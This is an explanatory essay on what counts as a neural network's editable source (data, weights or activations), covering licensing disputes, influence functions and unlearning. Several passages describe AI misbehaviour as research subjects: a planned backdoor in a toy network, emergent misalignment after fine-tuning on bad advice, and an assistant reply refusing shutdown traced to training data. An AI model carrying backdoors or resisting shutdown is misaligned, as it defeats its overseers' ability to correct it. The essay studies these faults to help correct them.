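# What the editable source of a neural network is, and why it matters for correction

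## Networks, training runs and what source code is for

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. A program called a compiler turns it into instructions that a computer carries out. When software misbehaves, a programmer finds the fault in the text, changes it and compiles again. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, has no such text. Its developers have a large amount of training data and a procedure for learning from it. The procedure produces a very long list of numbers, which the network uses when it runs to compute further, temporary numbers for each input. Developers can intervene at any of three levels: the data and procedure, the learned numbers, or the temporary numbers. Which level, if any, serves as the network's source code matters because it determines where to correct a model that has a fact wrong or behaves badly.

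### What a network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, most of which are multipliers. The network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple non-linear rule to the results and passes the new list on. Each round of this is called a layer, and a large network has dozens of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. It recomputes them for every input, using the same weights each time.

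Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, set out the arithmetic of a layer for a small model of their own. Without its rescaling steps, and with u for the numbers that enter the layer, it comes to this:

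u′ = u + Attention(u)

u″ = u′ + MLP(u′)

Both parts add their result to their input rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the stream as a shared channel, where each part reads from it and writes back a vector for later parts to use. Some directions in the stream's vector space correspond to things a person can name, such as a language or a topic, and these are called features.

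In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six models with all their data and code. The largest has about 379 billion weights in 61 layers, which fill 758 gigabytes. Its residual stream is only 6,144 numbers wide at each token.

### How training sets the weights

Training begins with random weights. The procedure runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error with a formula called the objective or loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. The largest K2 model went through 450,000 such steps, each on about 34 million tokens.

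Those steps were its pretraining, in which the model only predicts the next token of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The data ran to 15.1 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 86,000 years to finish it. A shorter stage on more carefully chosen text followed. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checking program scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. The team finished with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case demonstrations of good work in formats the model still handled badly.

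The whole process fits into two lines:

θ = Train(D, r, s)

output = f(x; θ)

D is the data. The recipe r covers the objective, the code and the settings. The random seed s is the number from which the computer derives its random choices. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), the seed fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. Training produces the weights, θ. In the second line, x is an input, f is the network, and h is the activations, which f computes on the way from x to the output.

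Training is messier in practice than on paper. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team averaged the last four saved copies of the pretrained weights before continuing, and later merged five specialist versions of the model into one by direct arithmetic on their weights. Engineers also intervened during the run. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from the nearest saved copy mostly led to the same jump, and the run got past it only after returning to step 196,000. A little later, the run restarted more than forty times from a single copy before a deeper rewind let it continue. Pretraining involved 40 such rewinds in all. The recipe that produced these weights therefore includes decisions that nobody had written down when the run began.

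### Three places to intervene

A developer can correct a network by changing its training inputs, its weights or its activations. Changing the data or the recipe and training again gives a new set of weights, Train(D′, r′, s). The developer can instead keep the existing weights θ and add a difference δ to get θ + δ. In model editing, a calculation supplies δ directly, without an ordinary training run. Fine-tuning also produces θ + δ, but the training procedure finds δ using examples and an objective that the developer chooses. The third option, steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. It replaces h with h + a·v, where v is a direction in the residual stream and a sets how strongly to push along it. For the largest K2 model, δ could have 379 billion entries, while v has 6,144.

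| What changes | Notation | Nearest thing in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Data and recipe | Train(D′, r′, s) | Editing the source and compiling again |
| Weights | θ + δ | Overwriting instructions in the compiled program |
| Activations | h + a·v | Changing a variable while the program runs |

The right-hand column is only an analogy. It is useful because programmers have long experience with the first two rows and know fairly precisely why they prefer the first.

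### One bug, two repairs

In February 2014 Apple fixed a bug in the code its devices used for secure connections. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate and signs a temporary key to prove that the certificate is its own. Apple's function for checking that signature ran a series of steps, each followed by an "if" statement that jumped to the end and reported an error if the step had failed. The jump was written `goto fail;`, and at one point somebody had entered it twice. As ImperialViolet explained in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), no "if" governed the second jump, so the program always took it. The function then skipped the signature check and ended with its error variable still set to success, which let an attacker on the same network pose as the bank.

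Repairing the source means deleting one line. Anyone who can read the language can tell before deleting it that the check will run again and that connections with valid signatures will still go through.

Apple released the fix for phones on a Friday and for Macs the following Tuesday, as Fortune reported in *Apple patches the Macs goto fail security hole* (2014). Over the weekend SektionEins, in *Apple OSX Mavericks 10.9.x SSL Key Exchange Verification Vulnerability (CVE-2014-1266)*, offered a binary patch, a change made directly to the compiled program. SektionEins could not fix the program by deleting the stray jump, because the code after it could never run and the compiler had left out the signature check. The check had to be written back in by hand. Several of the patch's 32 machine instructions only work out the length of the signature from the two bytes stored in front of it, a value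 the source calls `signatureLen`. SektionEins called the result "quick and dirty" and warned against using it on production systems. One of Sophos's experts wrote another unofficial patch, which Sophos offered in *Apple leaves Mac OS X coding error unpatched* (2014), partly to show that emergency fixes may only work around a problem.

The two repairs differ in several ways, and each difference gives a test that also applies to corrections in a neural network.

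*Legibility* is how well a person can predict what an edit will do by reading what is there to edit. One line is clearly more legible than 32 instructions. But people can still miss a fault in legible source. Apple shipped the doubled line in finished versions of its systems, and according to ImperialViolet, two widely used compilers gave no warning about a stripped-down copy of the mistake, even with the "all warnings" option on. A test could have caught it, but only with a specially built partner program that sends faulty signatures.

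*Reach* is how far a correction holds beyond the case that prompted it. For a language model, those other cases are new wordings, new situations and the logical consequences of a corrected fact. Deleting the line in the source repairs every version Apple compiles from it. But the patch from SektionEins covered only the 64-bit version, so users of the 32-bit version would have had to adapt the patch themselves.

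In 2017 Microsoft repaired Equation Editor, a 17-year-old component of Office that could overrun its memory when a document contained an overlong font name. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, compared the old and new files and concluded that someone had rewritten the machine instructions by hand, adding length checks in several places. Two months later Kolsek (2018) published a patch for another hole in the repaired program. It added a logically identical check in a place that Microsoft's patch had not covered.

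The same hand repair did extremely well on *locality*, the extent to which a correction leaves everything else unchanged. It altered five functions, and every function in the file stayed at its old address, which would be very unlikely after a fresh compilation. Kolsek could only guess why Microsoft had not rebuilt from source. A commenter under the post, self-described as a former Microsoft engineer who had made many such patches, argued that a narrow tweak to an old program is often better, because a full rebuild brings in small changes from newer tools and requires the company to recreate all its old tests. This is one person's account, but the commenter is right that rebuilding from source affects more than the line the programmer meant to change, and someone has to check the rest.

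*Durability* is how well a correction survives later changes, which for a model means later training. A line deleted from the source stays deleted in every later version, but somebody has to remake a binary patch each time the vendor ships a new file compiled from source that still contains the fault.

The remaining consideration is how much labour, machine time and money a correction takes. Microsoft's patcher had to fit each new instruction into the space of the old ones, and in one place swapped a fast copying routine for a slower, shorter one to gain a few bytes. 0patch observed in *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life* that each such patch may need a different trick, and thought it understandable that Microsoft then stopped supporting the program. Source code spares programmers this labour because recompiling usually takes little work, time or money. Recompiling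 can also be repeatable. By the standard in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, anyone who starts from the same source, tools and instructions should get the same file, bit for bit.

### Where training differs from compiling

Like compiling, training turns something people assembled into something a machine runs, but it costs far more. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that a full training run for an open model with 32 billion weights takes about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of later stages, and costs $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That estimate assumes the developers already have their best recipe and try nothing new along the way.

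An ordinary training run also doesn't repeat exactly. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues explain that this is why someone who follows a published recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights. Strictly speaking, then, the machine is a fourth input to Train. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the right settings make training repeatable on one platform, though generally not across different chips or software versions. Donaghy and colleagues forced every sum into a fixed order, so outsiders can replay any step of their run on quite different hardware and get identical bits. Their training ran about five times slower than an ordinary optimised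 version.

Differences in the last digit matter because they grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that a retrained model changes its answers on individual examples it used to get right.

On the whole, though, models from the same recipe resemble each other and differ mainly in details. van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty runs, ten seeds at each of five small sizes, and found highly consistent training with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. The predictions of larger models converged again late in training,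 but those of the smallest never did. Models agreed less on rare words and words that carry content than on frequent and purely grammatical ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a particular fact, because facts are largely expressed in rare and content-carrying words.

A programmer who deletes a line and recompiles can attribute any change in behaviour to that line. When a developer retrains a network on corrected data, its behaviour may also change because of randomness in training. To separate the two effects, the developer must train both the old version and the new one with several random seeds, each of which requires a full training run.

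## Which part of a model counts as its source

The *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL), a software licence, has a well-known definition of source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and it defines object code as every other form. The licence has to define source because it requires anyone who distributes a program under it to supply the source as well.

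This wording doesn't limit source to text. It defines source as the form in which people would choose to make a change. The word "preferred" matters because people can modify nearly anything. SektionEins managed to repair Apple's program by changing its machine instructions, but if it had had Apple's source, it would surely have deleted the line instead.

The licence also depends on compilation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues that access to source gives users real control only because a known, repeatable process turns that source into the program they run. The paper points out that someone who receives only a neural network's code or only its data cannot rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the published procedure.

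### The dataset as source, the weights as binary

In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, published an essay called "Software 2.0". *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017) summarises its main idea. Programmers write explicit instructions for ordinary software, whereas in Software 2.0 people specify the behaviour they want, for instance with example inputs and the right outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. That program consists of weights. Karpathy reported that he had tried coding directly in weights and found it "kind of hard".

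In *Engineering Philosophy*, Crosley (2026) sums up the essay by calling the dataset the source code and training the compiler. Notes on one of Karpathy's lectures, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), describe the resulting division of labour, in which a new kind of programmer labels data and the old kind maintains the tools around the dataset. If a car's vision system misses stop signs partly hidden by branches, the team collects and labels more pictures of such signs and trains the system again.

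The essay leaves some room for argument, since Karpathy also wrote that Software 2.0 "is written in" the weights, which would make the weights the code. The two statements are compatible if the weights are the language of the finished program and the dataset is what people edit. The GPL's test concerns only what people edit.

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) compares mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers, to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's binary file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's memory, and a feature to a variable.

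Someone reverse engineering a program sees memory without variable names and has to work out which parts of it hold which quantities. Similarly, a weight in a network describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so understanding the weight requires knowing what the activations on either side of it represent. This would be easier if every feature had its own neuron (a single position in a layer's list of numbers), but many neurons don't correspond to a single feature.

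Olah's table of parallels has no rows for source code or a compiler. The comparison works without them because reverse engineers start from the binary whether or not anyone still has the source. It is therefore good support for treating weights as a kind of binary, but not for the further claim that the training data is the source. A person could accept everything in Olah's note and still conclude that a neural network has no source.

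### Where training stops resembling compilation

Cost is the most obvious difference. It affects which form people prefer to modify, and the GPL defines source by that preference. But high cost alone doesn't turn a binary into source. If a program took $100,000 of machine time to compile, its source would still be the text.

Randomness in training requires extra testing, but the deeper problem is that a dataset specifies a model's behavior much less completely than source code specifies a program's. An appendix to a Debian proposal on AI models explains that "reproducing" a model usually means reaching similar performance, without matching it byte for byte. A compiler is held to a stricter standard because the source code, together with the rules of its language, defines what the program should do with every input. If the compiled program does something else, the compiler has a bug. A dataset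 contains only examples, and the training procedure determines how the model handles inputs unlike any of them. Two runs with different seeds may produce models that handle those inputs differently, and neither model would be an incorrect translation of the data.

There is also no line-by-line link between data and weights. A compiler can record which line of source each machine instruction came from, and programmers use these records to trace faults. Training adds up a long series of small updates:

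θ_T = θ_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

Here θ_0 is the random starting point, T is the number of steps (450,000 in the largest K2 model's pretraining), and Δ_t is the change that step t makes to the weights. Each Δ_t depends on the batch used at step t and on the weights that the earlier steps produced.

Suppose a false claim about a chemist appeared on one web page, in batch 1,000. Subtracting that batch's update, Δ_1000, from the finished weights would not remove the claim. The update also includes the effect of everything else in the batch, and the next 449,000 updates all started from weights that the page had already altered. Researchers can use methods such as influence functions to estimate how much a given example contributed to an answer, but they cannot identify the weights that hold the claim the way a debugger identifies a line of code.

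Finally, people can train weights further. An ordinary compiler cannot combine last year's binary with ten new lines of source to produce an improved program. A training procedure can do something very similar, because it needs some set of weights to start from and works just as well from finished ones as from random ones. The later stages of the K2 team's training worked this way. Kolsek and others have modified binaries, but they had to fit each instruction in by hand, whereas people who fine-tune a model use the same kind of tool that made it. In a comment under *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), a reader called kleptog overstated this difference, taking it to be fundamental that people can use weights as the input for new models but can only execute a binary.

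### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

These differences became a public dispute in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The Initiative kept the GPL's idea that users need the preferred form for making modifications, and named three components of that form for machine learning.

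Developers must release the complete code they used to process the data, train the system and run it. They must also release the parameters (the weights and similar settings). These might include copies saved partway through training and the final "optimizer state", the running figures that a training procedure keeps between steps and needs to resume smoothly. Finally, they must release "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It covers where all the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists the data that others can download or buy, and where to find it.

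The definition's text requires a thorough description of the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that developers must share any data that others may lawfully copy and pass on. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

The Initiative rejects the idea that training data is source code. It argues that humans program the Linux kernel in text that other developers can read and reliably rebuild, whereas language models acquire their abilities during training, often in ways that their creators cannot predict or repeat. It accepts that data is important for studying a model, but says that practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained one. Volunteers who helped to draft the definition judged the training and data-processing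 code more important for modification than the data. The Initiative also argues that if the definition required all the data, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche, with little room for fields such as medicine.

The argument from practice is the best of these, because it addresses the GPL's test. Unpredictable training makes a dataset unlike the source of the Linux kernel, but it doesn't make the weights any more like that source. The legal difficulty is real, but it concerns what developers may publish. A company that may not publish part of its program's source is still withholding source.

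Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, counted at least 20 organisations that had endorsed the definition within about a month, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, but reported growing discontent. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that the training data is the source code, because "it's how the model gets programmed", and suggested calling models released without it "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, replied in the comments that the definition does not permit secret data and that developers must release everything they legally can.

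Kühn (2024), of the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the Open Source AI Definition does not require developers to make their work reproducible by the public. According to Kühn, the Open Source Initiative had seen no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. Another critique, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, disputes a comparison between missing training data and the proprietary system libraries that many open programs rely on. It argues that people can run an open text editor on a proprietary operating system and check what the editor does, but that training data shapes a model's output in a way that a library does not.

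The two sides are closer on actual models than this exchange suggests. Neither side counts weights alone as open source. The Initiative's volunteers passed Pythia and OLMo, two families of models built for open research, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. Schneier's preferred term is also now in official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight models and explains that such models need not be open source.

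Kühn believes that public, freely licensed training data is the ideal form for modification, but conceded, as few others in the dispute did, that a table of numbers distilled from data is "philosophically much more complicated" than a binary and its source. Kühn expected a good answer to take at least a decade. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, has stopped looking for a single equivalent of source code. In slides for a 2025 talk, the foundation's Kooyman said that the parts of a machine-learning system that are not software have no such equivalent, and that users should be able both to train a model further and to retrain it from scratch. An earlier statement by the foundation, quoted in FOSS Force (2025), had asked for support for either "or both".

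### Debian's cancelled vote

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, had to face the question because its main archive accepts only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, the text from which the Open Source Initiative derived its original definition. In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou put forward *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). Under the proposal, models released under a free licence without their original training data or training program would not meet the guidelines and would stay out of the main archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who seconded it.

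A rival option, reproduced in a reply on Debian's mailing list (2025), would have let a model itself count as a preferred form in some cases. The original training data would have qualified, as would a base model together with the data for any fine-tuning. A model with tools for fine-tuning would sometimes have qualified too, provided that the original developers actually modified it that way and were not withholding a better form.

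Judging by what developers do gives different answers for different developers. *Re: A Different Take on AI* (2025) quotes Sam Johnston, who was sure that some would use the data and concluded that a release must include it. In an April 2025 message, a participant in a discussion prompted by the program GNU Backgammon suggested that developers who wanted to retrain a model might start over, and so might regard some of their old training data as a temporary by-product to throw away. Once they had discarded that data, they could not release it as "source".

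Debian never voted on either option. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou wrote that the community was underprepared and that a vote would have produced a less convincing result. Hartman's *Withdrawing my option* (2025) withdrew the alternative, which had not gathered enough seconders, on 8 May. Debian still lists the resolution under "Withdrawn". The August 2026 ballot in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) was about contributors' own use of language models and did not change the status of models without training data. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that contributors may continue to use language models "responsibly".

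Zhou's withdrawal included a good challenge to the view that weights are source. Zhou planned to use only a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to put a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) into a toy network, and then see how people would repair the network by modifying its matrices and vectors. Doing that by hand would be tedious. People who regard weights as source can fairly answer that they would fine-tune the network instead, but they would first have to know that the backdoor was there.

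A participant who wrote a long reply to the proposal (2025) expanded on this point, arguing that looking for tampering in a huge dataset is hard but possible, and that people will build tools for it, whereas looking for it in weights alone is a much harder reverse-engineering problem. The writer accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but doubted that they are enough for all. The writer also wanted source to let people see how the developers built the software and what choices they made. The Open Source Initiative largely agrees on that last point, since it too says that data matters for studying a model, so the remaining dispute is about modification.

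Arguing for weights in another reply, Mahinovs (2025) asked whether training data would still be the preferred form if using it required 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month and a few billion dollars. This objection is strong for the largest models, because hardly anyone outside a few companies could retrain them from the data. It is weak for small models, and Debian's archive also has to deal with those, including the ones in spelling checkers and backgammon programs. Mahinovs's figure is about a thousand times the $2.75 million that *Olmo 3* estimates for its own model. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* even argues that hardware is now powerful enough to rebuild large language models repeatedly.

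### One request, two answers

Suppose a company downloads a model's weights, builds a customer-service assistant on the model, and wants the assistant to know nothing about the company's competitors.

People who regard the training data as the source would delete every mention of the competitors and train the model again. This follows the request closely, since a model cannot repeat a document it wasn't trained on, but it takes a lot of work. Someone has to search trillions of tokens for company names, product names and misspellings, and decide what to do with an otherwise useful market survey that mentions a competitor once. The company then has to train the model again and run a full round of tests. If the model's publisher kept the data private, the company cannot do any of this.

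Those who regard the weights as source would point out that practitioners rarely work like this. Most would instead write some examples in which the assistant deflects questions about competitors, and fine-tune the existing weights on them. The company would get a usable assistant sooner and for far less money. But the examples only train the assistant to answer in a certain way. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and an unusual question might bring it out.

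The two sides have different requests in mind. If the company mainly wants to stop the assistant from recommending a competitor's products, fine-tuning is the sensible choice and retraining would be a waste. But if the company has to assure a court that the model contains nothing from a competitor's stolen documents, it needs to know what went into the training run, and the most direct remedy is to retrain without them.

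Other modifications divide in the same way:

| Change wanted | Likely place to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A friendlier tone with customers | Weights | Examples of the tone are cheap to write, and most of the model can stay as it is |
| No training on a certain set of documents | Data | Leaving them out achieves this directly |
| A network with a different number of layers | Data and recipe | The existing weights fit the existing design |
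| Removal of a bias that somebody planted | Data, if available | People can search documents for the bias and trace who supplied them |
| A different manner in one conversation | Activations | Other users keep the model they had |

Nobody in the licensing dispute argues that activations count as source, because the network computes them anew for each input and there is nothing to distribute. They can still be the most convenient place to make a change.

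The GPL refers to "the" preferred form for making modifications, and most programs have only one. Even for a program, though, the preferred form can depend on the change being made, as the former Microsoft engineer's defence of small binary patches showed. For neural networks, it usually does. A developer planning the next major version will probably revise the data and start a new training run, but will fix a fault in the current version by starting from its weights.

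Whether people prefer to edit the data or the weights also depends on the tools available. Cheaper training would make editing the data more attractive, while better ways of changing weights, including language models that work out the edits, would favour editing the weights.

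## Changing the data and training again

Correcting a model through its data means finding the examples behind a fault, deleting or changing them, and training again. Training leaves no line-by-line link from data to weights, so researchers must estimate which examples were responsible, a process called data attribution. It has helped explain real faults. *where do llm values come from* reports that Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused its model Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI, or AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

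### How much one example matters

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million examples takes a million training runs. The influence function estimates the same effect with calculus instead of retraining. Hampel introduced it to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose the training procedure counts one example, z, slightly more than once, and call the extra amount ε. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise

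L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ)

Here L is the total loss over all the examples and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z alone. At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

∇L(θ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight. The best θ changes a little as ε changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

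H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which measures how sharply the total loss curves as the weights move. Rearranging gives the influence of z on the weights:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The gradient gives the direction in which z pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for how firmly the whole dataset holds them in place. To get the effect on some behaviour φ, such as the probability of a particular answer, multiply by the gradient of φ:

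dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1.

For example, a model with a single weight θ might predict a taxi fare as θ times the distance. It learns from four records: two trips of 1 km for $2, one of 2 km for $4, and one of 2 km for which somebody typed $9 by mistake. The loss on each record is ½(θx − y)², where x is the distance and y the fare. The θ that minimizes the total loss is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x², which is 30/10 = 3. The model therefore predicts $3 per kilometre, although the true rate is $2.

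The Hessian is the sum of x², which is 10, and the gradient for a record is (θx − y)·x.

| Record | Gradient at θ = 3 | Influence on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km, $2 (two records) | (3 − 2) × 1 = 1 | −0.1 each |
| 2 km, $4 | (6 − 4) × 2 = 4 | −0.4 |
| 2 km, $9 | (6 − 9) × 2 = −6 | +0.6 |

Only the mistyped record pushes the rate up, so the scores identify it correctly. They predict the effect of deleting it less accurately. The formula gives a drop of $0.60, to $2.40 per kilometre, but training again on the other three records gives 12/6 = $2, the true rate. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the current model, which is inaccurate for a change as large as deleting one record in four. If the dataset held a hundred copies of each correct record, the estimated drop would be within 1% of the real one.

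### From four records to a language model

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with more than 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. They applied it to the MLP weights of models up to that size and searched part of the pretraining data for influential passages.

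One test used a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages had only words in common with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the passages shared the reply's theme. The top one came from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

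They also found two things that make correction harder. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so there was seldom a single document to delete. It also fell almost to zero when a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order, so a developer who adds a corrected sentence to the data can't assume the model will also learn the fact in the reverse order.

The derivation above assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is true of the taxi model but not of a large network. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions for networks match the results of real retraining poorly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops that assumption. Its method goes backwards through the whole training run and adds up how each example's updates affected the final output. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion weights,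 retrained it, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and real changes in loss. EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing.

Answering one question with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run, and its predictions get worse as more data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to answer many questions by combining them, but the largest language model they tested had 92 million weights. For larger models, researchers still rely mostly on approximations. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released free software that runs several of these methods on very large models and pretraining datasets.

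### Whether deleting the examples removes the fault

A developer needs to know whether removing the top-ranked examples removes the fault. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, using twelve random seeds for each choice of examples.

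Removing a random fifth of the examples left the misalignment rate almost unchanged. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores were therefore informative, but using them to remove examples barely reduced the misalignment. The examples differed in strength, since training on one selected 5% of them gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another gave only 20%. But the dataset was also highly redundant, since training on a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

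Other attempts have had mixed results. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examines broad behaviours that a model picks up in fine-tuning. Removing the top-scored examples often worked less well than removing random ones, whether the scores came from gradients, activations or another language model reading the documents. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports success with a narrower fault. A model had begun to comply with certain harmful requests during training on pairs of better and worse answers. Filtering out the flagged pairs and retraining significantly reduced this compliance.

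*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from filtering datasets that were half harmless and half bad. They scored examples against a direction in the activations that represents a trait such as "evil", instead of against one particular answer. The simplest version scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function. Filtering probably works better when a distinct part of the data causes the fault and the rest pulls the other way. In the career-advice experiment, however, everything left after filtering was still bad advice.

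Sometimes changing the training objective corrects a model better than deleting whole documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents cut it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then kept the documents and edited the training recipe instead, changing the objective to penalise about 2% of the tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and the model stayed about as fluent as before.

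### Retraining only part of a model

Sometimes the developer already knows which example to remove, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their record. Exact unlearning means producing a model that could have resulted from training without that record. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which does this without a full retraining run.

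The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them one at a time, so the model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on. Before adding each slice, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by a vote. Each record affects only one model, and only from the slice that contains it onwards. To delete a record, the developer removes it from the data, goes back to the copy saved before that slice was added, and retrains from there.

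If data is split into ten shards of four slices each, and training time grows in proportion to the data, retraining one shard from scratch takes a tenth as long as a full run. The four stages within a shard take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of time, or 10 in all. Deleting data from slice 1 requires repeating all 10 units, from slice 2 the last 9, from slice 3 the last 7, and from slice 4 the last 4. The average is 7.5 units, or 75% of the shard's training time, so a typical deletion takes 7.5% as long as a full run. If a $2.75 million run like the one *Olmo 3* describes could be split this way, a typical deletion would cost about $206,000.

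SISA saves less retraining when deletions arrive together, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. With ten shards, k randomly placed records are expected to fall in a share 1 − 0.9ᵏ of them, which is 65% for ten records and over 99% for fifty. SISA is therefore much better suited to deleting one person's record than to removing a false claim that dozens of websites have copied.

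It also lowers accuracy, because each model sees only a tenth of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the result "an ensemble of weak learners". According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), accuracy stays high on simple tasks, but complex ones need other methods such as transfer learning, in which each shard's model starts from one already trained on other data. For a language model, this would lose much of the benefit, because only data added after pretraining could be deleted with little retraining.

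### How legible training data is

People can read documents in a way they can't read weights. But legibility is about predicting what an edit will do, and people who can read every word of a dataset still get those predictions wrong. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* examines Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers that its makers built carefully to improve models. Training on it improved general performance but also made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

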